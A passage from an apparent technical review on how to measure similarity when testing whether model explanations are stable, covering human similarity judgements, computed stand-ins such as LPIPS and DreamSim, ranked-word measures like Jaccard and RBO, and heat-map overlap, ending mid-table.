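*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to neural networks, which usually give each picture one fixed position. Suppose we describe three pictures by two features, (vehicle, animal), so that a horse-drawn cart is (1, 1), a canoe is (1, 0) and a dog is (0, 1). We can measure the similarity of two pictures by multiplying their values for each feature, multiplying each product by a weight and adding the results.

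| Pair | Equal weights (1, 1) | Deer as context (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| horse-cart and canoe | 1 | 0.2 |
| horse-cart and dog | 1 | 1 |
| canoe and dog | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the canoe and the dog tie as the closest match for the horse-cart. If adding a picture of a deer as context lowers the weight of "vehicle" to 0.2, the dog becomes the closest match and the canoe becomes the odd one out. The features and weights are invented, but the three pictures and the deer come from the paper. With the deer as context, people chose the canoe as the odd one out, and so did the model that used context. The model without context chose the dog.

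In the full model, each picture is a list of 768 numbers, and a matrix replaces the two weights. The similarity of pictures i and j in context c is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two lists after a learned adjustment that ignores context. A small network computes the matrix A_c from the context picture. In the example, A_c would have 0.2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The full matrix can also weight mixtures of features. Born and colleagues point out that this differs from human attention, which keeps to certain fixed dimensions. It also makes the weights harder to interpret, because a mixture of hundreds of numbers has no name like "vehicle".

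The data came from an earlier study in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues grouped the two chosen pictures with each of the six rejected ones. In each group, they treated the rejected picture as the odd one out and used the central picture as the context. This gave about 1.25 million trials, of which they kept about 126,000 for testing. They added the context matrix to six versions of three image networks, including versions that some of the same researchers had earlier adjusted to fit human judgements. Accuracy rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points in every case. For one network, it rose from 58% to 68%, where guessing would give 33%. They report a relative gain of up to 15%, but their detailed results range from 11% to 17%.

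Part of this gain may have little to do with changing weights. Participants chose the pictures most like the central one, not an odd one out, and the model without context was not given the central picture. A much simpler model that rejected the picture least like the central one might also do well, but the paper does not include this comparison. Its limitations section mentions that the conversion assumes the two chosen pictures resemble each other, which the original task did not require. Each trial also records only one person's answer. The study therefore shows that context helps to predict human choices, but not how much of the improvement comes from reweighting features.

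### Who did what to whom

Weights can make a feature count for more or less, but they can't record how the features fit together. As lists of features, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are both just dog, man and bite, so the contrast model gives them the highest possible similarity whatever the weights. Adding features such as "dog as biter" and "man as biter" would distinguish the sentences, but the list would then need a separate feature for every combination of thing and role, and these new features would contain the structure that the plain list left out.

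Structural alignment means comparing two things by matching the parts that play the same role in each before counting what they share. Gentner and Markman describe three constraints on the process:

- Each part matches at most one part on the other side.
- If two relations match, the things they relate must match as well.
- People prefer matches that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes, over the same number of scattered ones.

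This allows the two sentences to be aligned either by object, which pairs the dog with the dog and the man with the man even though their roles are swapped, or by role, which pairs the two biters and the two victims.

Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Structural Alignment during Similarity Comparisons*, tested whether people match objects by appearance or by role. They drew eight pairs of scenes in which similar-looking objects had different roles. In one scene a man gives a woman food, and in the other a very similar woman gives food to a squirrel. The experimenter pointed to the woman in the first scene and asked which object in the second went with her. Choosing the other woman is a match by appearance, and choosing the squirrel, which also receives food, is a match by role. Some participants had first rated how similar the two scenes were.

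Participants matched by role 42% of the time without that similarity rating and 69% of the time after it. Studying the pictures for a memory test had no such effect (44%). In a repeat with 72 students, the figures were 47% without the rating, 69% after it, and 39% when students rated the scenes' artistic merit instead. Comparing the scenes for similarity, rather than just looking at them carefully, made people notice roles.

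The next two experiments found where the effect stops.

| Material | Role matches without rating similarity | Role matches after rating similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Rug patterns with many symmetrical parts | 14% | 61% |
| Rug patterns with few parts | 33% | 28% |
| Rows of plain circles or squares | 9% | 61% |
| Rows of detailed objects, such as palm trees | 22% | 22% |

People matched by role when the structure was rich or the objects were plain, and by appearance when the structure was thin or the objects were detailed. The groups were small, with 12 people each for the rugs and eight for the rows, so the percentages are rough. But structural alignment predicts this trade-off, and Markman and Gentner had simulated it on a computer beforehand.

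In studies that Gentner and Markman review, people who had to answer within about a second relied on matches between individual objects, and matches by role mattered more when people had longer to answer. A tester who hurries participants may therefore measure a different notion of similarity from one who gives them time to think.

Alignment also affects which differences people notice. An alignable difference is one between corresponding parts. For example, hotels and motels both have a location, but hotels are in cities and motels are on highways. A non-alignable difference is a feature of one thing that has no counterpart in the other, such as a kitten's fur when a kitten is compared with a magazine. Gentner and Markman gave people 40 word pairs, half of them similar, and five minutes to name one difference for as many pairs as they could. On average, people named 11.4 differences for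 similar pairs (9.0 of them alignable) but only 5.9 for dissimilar pairs (3.9 of them alignable). If people simply compared lists of features, we would expect the opposite result, since dissimilar things have more differences to find.

Alignable differences also lower judged similarity more than nonalignable ones. People compared a drawing of a man shooting an arrow at a target with two versions that added the same bird. They judged the version with the bird elsewhere to be more similar to the original than the one in which the man shot at the bird instead of the target. The second version also moved the target, which could have affected the answers, though Gentner and Markman cite a variant that avoids this problem.

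Roles can matter just as much in a loan application. Suppose one applicant guaranteed her brother's loan and he defaulted, while another defaulted on a loan that her brother had guaranteed. The two files contain nearly the same words, but a loan officer would treat them very differently. An attribution that scores each word could give "guaranteed", "brother" and "defaulted" the same scores in both files. Those scores are faithful if the model ignores word order, but if it distinguishes the cases, word scores alone cannot show that the applicant is the guarantor in one and the borrower in the other.

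### Relational similarity between pictures

In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether image measures can detect this kind of similarity. One of their examples pairs a row of matches at different stages of burning with a row of bananas at different stages of ripening. The objects, colours and shapes differ, but both pictures show something changing step by step.

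To train their own similarity measure, Nguyen and colleagues collected 532 groups of pictures that shared a pattern and had a model write one caption for each group without naming the objects, such as "transformation of {subject} over time". People checked these captions, and a second model learned from them to caption about 114,000 more pictures. A filter had selected these pictures from a very large web collection because they seemed to contain a pattern worth transferring. The team then trained a model that handles both images and text to place pictures with similar captions close together.

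For each of 1,000 pictures, the test used each measure to find the most similar picture in a set of about 28,000. The language model GPT-4o then scored each match from 0 to 10 on how well it shared the relations in the original.

| Measure | What it learned from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Network features that track visual resemblance | 4.56 |
| DINO | Pictures without labels | 5.14 |
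| CLIP | Pictures with ordinary captions | 5.91 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' measure | Captions that leave out the objects | 6.77 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that existing measures fail to capture relational similarity, but the scores support a milder conclusion. CLIP scores less than one point out of ten below their measure, and pictures that look alike often share relations too. Their measure also had an advantage, because all the query pictures and half of the search collection had passed the same filter as its training data. That filter kept only about seven pictures in a thousand, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary photographs.

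People also compared the new measure's matches with those of each rival measure, giving about 900 responses per rival. They preferred the new measure's match in 42.5% to 60.7% of responses, depending on the rival, and could also call the two matches equal. Because the instructions asked them to look for relational similarity, this shows that people recognise it when asked to, but not that they would use it if the question were simply "Which is more similar?"

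Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that one picture can contain several relational patterns, and that the problem of telling the model which one a user means remains unsolved. The burning matches, for example, also form a row, grow shorter and show something being used up. Goodman's objection therefore applies to relations as much as to colours and shapes.

### Stating the requirement for one respect at a time

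The stability requirement can meet the objection by naming the respect: if two cases are alike in respect r, the parts of their explanations that concern r should be alike. This is a proposal that builds on Goodman and on Medin and colleagues, not an established test. Write e_r(x) for the part of x's explanation that concerns r, and d_r for dissimilarity in that respect. For every respect on a stated list, the requirement is then

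d_E(e_r(x), e_r(y)) ≤ L_r · d_r(x, y).

Applicants x and y both earn £30,000, but only y has missed a payment. A test on the whole explanation adds up all the differences between their explanations, so it can't distinguish a proper response to the missed payment from an unexplained change in how income is treated. The new requirement checks each part separately, so the income parts should match because the incomes do, while the payment parts may differ.

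The original attributions fail this test, since income scores 0.60 for x and 0.20 for y. This may only be because of how the explainer reports its scores. Suppose income adds 0.32 to the approval score of both applicants, while the payment record adds 0.21 for x and subtracts 1.29 for y. If the explainer reports each contribution as a share of the total, ignoring signs, income's share is 60% for x but only 20% for y, because the payment record makes up more of y's total. The requirement therefore works better with contributions than with shares.

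Specifying the respect in which things are compared also breaks the chain of similarity from Jamaica through Cuba to Russia. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in geography, and Cuba is similar to Russia in politics, but neither respect links all three. Chains within one respect remain, such as the £10 steps in income that link £30,000 to £50,000.

A respect can also be a role, such as who owes the money in the two applications involving a brother. The applicants differ in that respect no matter how many words their files share, so the test allows their explanations to differ there. However, an explanation that is only a list of word scores cannot express this difference.

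In some models, the effect of one respect depends on another. Suppose a lender's model considers income only for applicants with no missed payments. If x has missed no payments and y has missed one, a faithful explanation would give income some weight for x and none for y, even if their incomes are equal. Because d_r is then zero, the explanation fails the stability test for any value of L_r. The tester could treat income and payment history as a single respect, or test income only among applicants with the same payment history. Both require the tester to know something about how the model works.

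Heat maps pose a different difficulty because their parts aren't named, as the columns of a table are (for example, "income"). Before testing whether the horse-cart and the dog are similar with respect to the animal, someone has to decide which pixels belong to the animal and whether the harness counts.

The list of respects is also a choice. If nobody lists "scanner" as a respect for chest X-rays, the test doesn't check whether X-rays from the same scanner get consistent explanations. If the list is very long, each respect covers little, and as Medin and colleagues argue, likeness in one respect supports few conclusions about anything else. A rejected applicant can conclude that the bank's reasons also apply to a friend only if the two are alike in every respect that matters to the decision. Combining those respects into one judgement again requires weights, and the purpose of the comparison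 narrows the choice of weights but doesn't settle it.

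## Computed stand-ins for human judgement

Human judgements are slow to collect, and a lender that tests its explanations on new applicants every week keeps needing more of them. Testers therefore use a stand-in for people's answers, a similarity score usually computed by a neural network. Its usefulness depends on the question people answered, how well it predicts new answers, and how much people agreed with each other.

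### From odd-one-out choices to an embedding

Many stand-ins for human judgements of image similarity are based on people's choices instead of ratings, because people find it hard to score pairs of images consistently (*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, 2026). In a common task, a person sees three items (a triplet) and picks the odd one out, which marks the other two as the most similar pair.

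One of the largest collections of human similarity judgements covers 1,854 everyday objects, with one photograph of each. These objects can be grouped into 1.06 billion different triplets. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports 4.7 million judgements, less than half a percent of that number.

An embedding fills in the rest. It gives each object i a list of numbers, xᵢ, and the similarity s(i, j) of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, as in the earlier example of the horse-drawn cart. The probability that people pair i with j and reject k is then

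P(reject k) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, j) + exp s(i, k) + exp s(j, k)].

Fitting adjusts the numbers to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The cart's values for (vehicle, animal) were (1, 1), the canoe's were (1, 0) and the dog's were (0, 1). With these values, the formula gives a 42% chance that people reject the canoe, 42% the dog and 16% the cart. If most people reject the canoe, fitting might raise the cart's value for "animal" from 1 to 2, raising the chance of that choice to 67%.

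In a real fit, researchers label each dimension afterwards by looking at which objects score highly on it. The THINGS choices produced 66 dimensions, such as "colourful" and "animal-related". An earlier fit to 1.46 million choices had found 49. Some of the 66 came from splitting earlier dimensions, for instance into "plant-related" and "green".

The third item in a triplet affects whether people judge the other two to be similar. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the third material was paper, but not when it was tin. The study defines similarity as the probability of choosing two materials together, averaged over all third items. A tester who uses such a score measures similarity in an average context, which may differ from the context of the model's decision.

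### The ceiling set by disagreement

Researchers test an embedding on choices they did not use to fit it. No embedding can predict all of these choices, because people disagree. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* collected four responses to each of 1,218 triplets, each with two possible answers. All four responses agreed on 47% of the triplets, three agreed on 36%, and the responses to the rest were evenly split. A predictor that always gave the majority answer would match about 82% of the responses. The study's nine-dimensional embedding matched 77% of held-out choices, so disagreement between people accounts for most of its errors.

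For the THINGS objects, the embedding was right 64% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68%. But people who saw the same triplet again 16 to 20 trials later repeated their choice 86% of the time. Although some may have remembered their first answer, the gap between 68% and 86% still suggests that much of the disagreement is between people who each have a fairly steady view. A single embedding for everyone cannot represent those differences.

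### Image measures from LPIPS to human-aligned models

An embedding of this kind covers only the pictures in the study. If those include a red apple but not a green one, the embedding has no entry for the green one. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* solved this by having a neural network predict the 66 dimensions for new pictures. A stability test needs a similar function that accepts any input.

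LPIPS is an early and still common example. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 judgements, which took about three seconds each. LPIPS runs two patches through a network that learned some other task, usually classification, and compares the activations:

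d(x, x₀) = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (y − y₀)‖².

Here y and y₀ are the activations at one position, rescaled to length 1, and w contains a weight for each channel, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to the human judgements. Without fitted weights, distances computed from three classification networks matched 67% to 69% of judgements, compared with 63% for Euclidean distance between pixels. People were 74% consistent with one another, and guessing would score 50%. On the output of real image-processing software, the fitted weights added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, so most of the match came from the networks' original training rather than the human data.

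Zhang and colleagues chose small patches so that the picture's meaning would matter less. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses the human judgements they collected as a benchmark for low-level similarity. LPIPS is therefore a reasonable replacement for pixel distance when a tester blurs or compresses an image, but it has little to do with whether two photographs both show a dog in the same pose.

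*DreamSim* (2023) compares whole images, including layout, pose and content. Its training data cover about 20,000 triplets of synthetic images and include only judgements that are nearly automatic and shared by all observers. This restriction makes the data clean but leaves out the cases on which people differ. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* instead uses odd-one-out judgements about a named aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. Its measure takes the aspect's name as an input, which a stability requirement for one aspect at a time would need.

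The human-aligned models of Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, come from a process with three steps:

1. They took SigLIP, a network that had learned from captioned images, and fitted a linear adjustment of its representations to the THINGS choices. Its accuracy on THINGS triplets rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling that they put at 66.7%.
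2. This adjusted network, the "teacher", answered ten million new triplets of ImageNet photographs.
3. They retrained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each answer.

All the human information comes from people's choices about 1,854 pictures. The teacher extends those choices to the other pictures, and people supplied none of the ten million answers.

To test the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, with five people for each triplet.

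| Triplet | Original models | Retrained models | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three pictures from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The retrained models beat the human figure in the first row because the two figures measure different things. The human figure is how often one person matched the majority of the other four. A majority answer evens out individual quirks, so a good model can match it more often than a typical person does.

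The gains are largest for broad distinctions. Before retraining, one network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. Most stability tests, however, compare inputs within one category, such as two chest X-rays. On triplets within one category, the weaker models improved, but the best score stayed at 62.9%.

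Good results on everyday photographs are also weak evidence of good results on specialised images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues needed only 300 triplets to show that none of the medical image models they checked against a radiologist did reliably better than chance. A tester can run the same check before adopting a stand-in, with a small fraction of the effort of judging every pair.

### The Aligned Machine benchmark

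Embedding models also compare words with words and words with pictures. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, tested twelve widely used models. They asked 115 volunteers which of two pairs of items was more similar. The items were single words and pictures of the things the words name. Each volunteer judged 25 comparisons, giving 2,875 judgements on 872 different comparisons. A model agrees with a person if the pair the person chose has the higher cosine similarity.

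| Models | Words | Pictures | Word with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven text models | 57–69% | – | – |
| Five multimodal models | lowest of the three, some below 50% | 58.5–63.5% | 51.5–56.1% |

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had the highest agreement with human judgements. Li and colleagues suggest that matching words to pictures makes multimodal models somewhat less precise about words. Guessing would score 50%, and because the benchmark has only 100 word comparisons, a score slightly below that can't be distinguished from guessing.

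Disagreement among the human judges is a bigger problem. In the 161 comparisons judged by exactly two people, the two agreed on 85, or 53%. Nearly all of these must be comparisons of words with pictures, which received 1.4 judgements each on average, while the word comparisons received about nine. If a share p of people prefers one answer, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.53 when p is 0.62. Even a measure that always picked the more popular answer would then match at most about 62% of individual answers. Given this rough estimate, the multimodal models' 51.5% to 56.1% looks less poor.

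Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement as real differences in how people see similarity. But they formed the pairs by shuffling words at random, so the words in most pairs probably have little in common, and people may have guessed which pair was more similar. Nobody judged the same comparison twice, so the data can't separate real differences from guessing.

### Negation, antonyms and swapped roles

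The benchmark contains no sentences, although loan files and medical reports consist of them. A measure of sentence similarity can fail when a small change in wording reverses the meaning. A tester can check for this with triplets made up of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence that contradicts it or swaps who does what to whom. The table gives the scores for three such triplets under the simplest text measure, the cosine similarity between word counts (treating the possessive "'s" as a word).

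| First sentence | Paraphrase | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| She has never missed a payment | She has always paid on time: 0.33 | She has missed a payment: 0.91 |
| The bank approved the loan | The bank granted the loan: 0.86 | The bank declined the loan: 0.86 |
| Ann guaranteed Ben's loan | Ann is the guarantor of Ben's loan: 0.63 | Ben guaranteed Ann's loan: 1.00 |

The measure ranks the wrong sentence closer in the negation and swapped-role examples, and it can't separate the antonyms. Averaging a fixed vector for each word would also give the two sentences about Ann and Ben a similarity of 1, because the average ignores word order.

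Modern sentence embeddings account for word order and context, so they can do better, but their training does not guarantee it. Words such as "approved" and "declined" occur in similar sentences, so a network that learns from surrounding words may place them close together. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have a weakness like the one they found in vision models, because language models are also trained mainly to tell close matches apart. Error rates will differ between embeddings and fields, so the tester should write such triplets in the domain's vocabulary and count how often the paraphrase comes out closer.

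### Language models as judges

A tester can also ask a language model directly for a similarity rating. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated Tversky and Gati's country study on eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. Each model rated the 21 pairs of countries in both orders, using three wordings of the question and four temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), for a total of 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature.

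They counted a setting as human-like if ratings were significantly higher with the less prominent country first and the difference was no longer significant when one prompt contained both orders. They report nine such settings in the text but list eight in the table. At their 5% significance level, about five of the 96 settings would meet the first condition by chance alone, so this is very weak evidence of an order effect.

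Uprety and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B can match human judgement in some settings, using the original study as their standard. But in the large replication by Klein and colleagues, the order of the countries made practically no difference to people's ratings. If the replication is the standard instead, the models match human judgement in the many settings where they show no order effect.

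More recently, Muttenthaler and colleagues gave their odd-one-out triplets to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained models. Later language models may do better. Researchers already rely on language models as judges; Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to score their matches for relational similarity.

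### Similar texts written by a language model

A language model can also write similar inputs instead of rating similarity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* to test sparse autoencoders, a tool for explaining language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as watermelons. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it, but this can't reveal similar texts that fail to activate it.

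Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 text snippets that activate a feature, without describing the feature, and had it write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. This is a kind of stability test, in which inputs that count as similar should activate the same part of the explanation.

Of the 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, most responded to more than half of the new texts. The paper says "many" did not, but 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer, and 23 (2%) to a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages exclude rare features and those that need a long stretch of context, which made up 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries.

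This test uses GPT-4.1-mini's notion of similarity, and people checked only a sample of its output. Raters saw an unlabelled mix of control texts and 62 texts that had failed to activate the corresponding feature. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and said the same of 83% of actual examples. The generated texts therefore seem to be fair tests, although at least one rater was an author of the paper and the check covered only highly interpretable features.

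A low score does not show what caused it. Tian and colleagues mention one known cause, feature absorption, in which a general mathematics feature stays inactive on a text about algebra because a narrower algebra feature activates instead. An explanation that lists the active features would then change from "mathematics" to "algebra" between two texts that people find alike. Someone who knew how the two features were related might not count that as a change.

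### What a stand-in adds or leaves out

Every stand-in reflects the question its raters were asked. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, asked separate groups of students about the same 190 objects. One group chose the two objects most similar in appearance, another the two most similar in concept, and a third the two most likely to occur together. The third group's instructions paired a chick with a tractor rather than a parrot, because chicks and tractors both belong on a farm. A stand-in fitted to one group's answers would give the wrong similarities for another group's question. When raters are told only to pick the odd one out, each chooses their own criterion, so a stand-in fitted to their answers mixes several criteria.

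A stand-in that is a distance is also symmetric. This matters little for literal comparisons, since the best evidence shows almost no asymmetry in people's ratings. LPIPS is symmetric but breaks the triangle inequality, because it squares the differences between activations. Suppose two photographs are a distance of 1 apart in their weighted activations, and a gradual morph leads from one to the other in n equal steps along a straight line. Each step has a length of 1/n but a squared length of 1/n², so the n squared lengths add up to only 1/n. Under a Lipschitz bound, the earlier argument about chains then implies that the explanations of the two photographs may differ by at most L/n, which is 0.01L for 100 steps and 0.0001L for 10,000. An explainer can meet the bound for every number of steps only by giving both photographs the same explanation.

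Cosine similarity, the usual score for text, has the same flaw when testers turn it into a distance by subtracting it from 1, because the result is half the squared distance between the two vectors after rescaling them to length 1. Taking the square root fixes this in both cases.

Finally, a stand-in that is a neural network may react to changes people cannot see. Suppose an invisible change moves an explanation by 0.5. If people would put the dissimilarity of the two images at 0.01, the ratio of explanation change to image dissimilarity is 50 and the explainer fails badly. If the same change disturbs the stand-in so that it returns 1, the ratio is 0.5 and the explainer may pass. The risk is probably greatest when the stand-in and the explained model are built on the same network, because a change that disturbs one is then likely to disturb the other. *LipSim* (2023) addresses this with a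 provably robust similarity measure. A tester with an ordinary stand-in can instead assign a small fixed dissimilarity to any two images that differ by less than people can see, whatever the network returns.

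## When two explanations count as the same

After deciding which inputs are similar, a tester still has to choose the explanation distance, d_E. The usual choice, Euclidean distance, compares every score in one explanation with its counterpart in the other. But people usually look at only the first few words of a list or the brightest part of a heat map, so several measures compare only rankings or regions.

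### Four measures for lists of words

*Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) gives the example of a patient who reports feeling really sick, having a rash all over the body and being worried. An altered version changes "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". An explainer ranks the words in each version by their influence on the diagnosis.

| Rank | Original text | Altered text |
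|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

Four common measures compare such lists, and each can give a score between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical):

- The Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two lists together. Here that is 4/10, or 0.40.
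- Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moved. The four shared words moved 1, 1, 2 and 1 places. Each of the three missing words gets a penalty of half the list's length, 3.5, which brings the total to 15.5. Dividing by 24, the largest possible total for two orderings of the same seven words, and subtracting from 1 gives 0.35.
- Kendall's tau counts the pairs of words whose order is reversed. The four shared words form six pairs, and only "rash" and "body" have swapped.
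- Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and works out what share of the words the lists have in common at each depth. It then averages these shares, with each depth counting p times as much as the one before.

In symbols, if A_d is the shared fraction of the top d words, then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …).

In the example, the shares are 0, 1, 0.67, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.57. If the share stays at 0.57 beyond the end of the lists, RBO is 0.39 for p = 0.5 and 0.54 for p = 0.9. A lower p gives more weight to the top of the lists.

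Burger reports a Kendall similarity of 0 for these lists, although five of the six shared pairs kept their order. The printed formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, rather than reversed pairs, and here all seven positions differ. One new word at the top can therefore reduce the similarity to 0 by pushing every other word down a place. The Kendall results below use the same formula, so they are weak evidence about the textbook measure.

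### How the measure changes the verdict

In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of similarity measure matters. They used LIME to explain DistilBERT, a small language model, on tweets labelled for gender bias, which averaged 11 words, and patients' descriptions of symptoms, which averaged 29. They had planned to include film reviews, but estimated that this would take about 125 days on their graphics processor.

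Burger and colleagues altered each text with a search that replaced words one at a time with close neighbours from a word embedding, choosing the replacement that changed the explanation most. DistilBERT's predicted class had to stay the same, and the text was supposed to keep its meaning. The attack succeeded if the similarity between the original and new explanations fell below a threshold of 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. They ran the search with nine similarity measures: RBO with three values of p, and three other measures, each both in plain form and weighted by each word's LIME score. With 50 texts for each combination of measure and threshold, that made 1,800 altered texts per dataset.

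The table shows how often the attack succeeded at the 50% threshold. The columns marked "with synonyms" show the success rate after a correction, explained below, that was not applied to the weighted measures.

| Measure | Symptoms | Symptoms, with synonyms | Tweets | Tweets, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 100% | 96% | 100% | 86% |
| Jaccard | 98% | 8% | 88% | 0% |
| Spearman | 92% | 0% | 83% | 2% |
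| Kendall, weighted | 72% | – | 74% | – |
| Spearman, weighted | 60% | – | 43% | – |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 20% | 12% | 28% | 14% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Jaccard, weighted | 2% | – | 0% | – |

On the symptom texts, LIME is unstable in all cases or almost none, depending on the similarity measure. Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall and plain Jaccard are too sensitive to be very useful and that RBO is a good compromise.

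A threshold of 50% means something different for each measure, though. For two lists of equal length, Jaccard falls below 0.50 when more than a third of the words differ. RBO with p = 0.5 gives half its weight to the top word. If the top word changes, the score can't exceed 0.50, and if it stays, the score is at least about 0.69. At thresholds of 50% and 60%, this measure therefore in effect tests only whether the top word changed, which is why its success rate is the same at both, 24% for symptoms and 40% for tweets. This test ignores everything further down the list, which may suit someone who reads only the first word of an explanation.

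Some of the instability also comes from LIME's random sampling. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, warn that scores near 0.70 approach the variation between LIME runs on certain datasets or with unusual sampling settings. Replacing words lowers the score further. In successful Jaccard attacks on the symptom texts at the 50% threshold, the search replaced 17% of the words. If the explanation listed every word, that alone would reduce Jaccard to 0.71, even if each new word had the same rank and weight as the old one.

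### Credit for synonyms

In another of the symptom texts, the patient has heartburn, feels like choking when eating, and vomits a lot. The search changed "vomit" to "puked" and one "lot" to "lots". "Vomit" ranked third in the original explanation, with a weight of 0.35, and "puked" ranked third in the new one, with a weight of 0.34. A reader would learn the same thing from either word, but Jaccard counts one word as lost and another as gained. On the full lists, the two explanations scored 0.75 by RBO with p = 0.5, 0.72 by Jaccard, 0.50 by Spearman and 0.10 by Kendall.

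To correct this, Burger and colleagues give partial credit for synonyms. The search records which word replaced which, so each original word has a known counterpart. A function Syn gives each pair a value between 0 and 1, with 1 for identical words, and the corrected Jaccard index is

(sum of Syn over the original words and their counterparts) / (number of different words in the two lists).

In the rash example, this raises the score from 0.40 to 0.64. Even perfect synonyms would raise it only to 0.70, because the denominator still counts "worried" and "alarmed" as two words. Burger also describes a version that counts each such pair once, which would give about 0.91.

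On the symptom texts, the correction cut the attack success rate from 98% to 8% under Jaccard and from 92% to 0% under Spearman. A modest rise in similarity was enough to cause these drops, because the search stopped as soon as the plain score fell below the threshold, which left most successful attacks just below it. In the Jaccard attacks, the correction raised the average similarity from 0.47 to 0.57, moving most cases back above 0.50. The search also never tried to lower the corrected score, so the 8% doesn't measure how often an attack aimed at that score would succeed. Burger lists this as a limitation.

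Another reason for Spearman's fall to zero is that the corrected footrule divides the number of places a word moved by its synonym score. A replacement that keeps its rank moves zero places, so it adds nothing to the distance even if it's a poor synonym. As long as Syn is above zero, replacing "vomit" with "laugh" in third place would add no more than replacing it with "puked".

The synonym scores are doubtful because they are cosine similarities between word vectors trained on tweets, and such vectors can place antonyms close together. The method is also somewhat circular, because the search picks replacements that are close in a word embedding and the correction then rewards closeness in a word embedding. Burger repeated the analysis with a second set of vectors and with WordNet, a database that lists synonyms. Averaged over the four thresholds, Jaccard's success rate on the symptom texts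 fell from 64% to 8% with the original vectors, 7% with the second set and 28% with WordNet. All three results support the claim that plain Jaccard exaggerates instability, but they give different estimates of how much.

Some altered texts also read badly. In a description of headaches, the search turned "pain relievers" into "agony relievers". To reach the 30% threshold, it kept replacing words until the patient had been "assuming" headaches and had "strived taking" the tablets. A reader may no longer consider these texts similar to the original. If so, a change in the explanation is justified, and giving credit for synonyms hides the fact that the inputs were poorly chosen.

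### Heat maps that shift by a few pixels

Heat maps have a similar problem with position. Top-k overlap, the usual measure for images and one of the three parts of the FASS score, takes the k highest-scoring pixels in each map and divides the number that appear in both by k. If every highlighted pixel moves slightly, the overlap can fall to zero even though both maps still highlight the same petal of a flower.

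Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that much of the reported fragility of attributions comes from this measure. Under top-k overlap, they found, random noise can look as damaging as an attack designed to disturb the explanation. Their remedy has two parts. The first counts a pixel as matched if it lies within w pixels of any top pixel in the other map, horizontally and vertically. If S and T are the two sets of top pixels, and N_w(S) is S together with everything in the surrounding squares of side 2w + 1, the score is

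|T ∩ N_w(S)| / k,

and a second version swaps S and T. The other part spreads out the top pixels. It picks the highest-scoring pixel, rules out its neighbours, picks the highest of those that remain, and repeats this until it has k pixels.

For one photograph of a flower, the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels before and after an attack was only 0.14. Allowing a distance of two pixels raised the score to 0.40, and spreading out the pixels as well raised it to 0.95. Averages for ImageNet photographs with random noise show the same pattern:

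| Attribution method | Top-1,000 overlap | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
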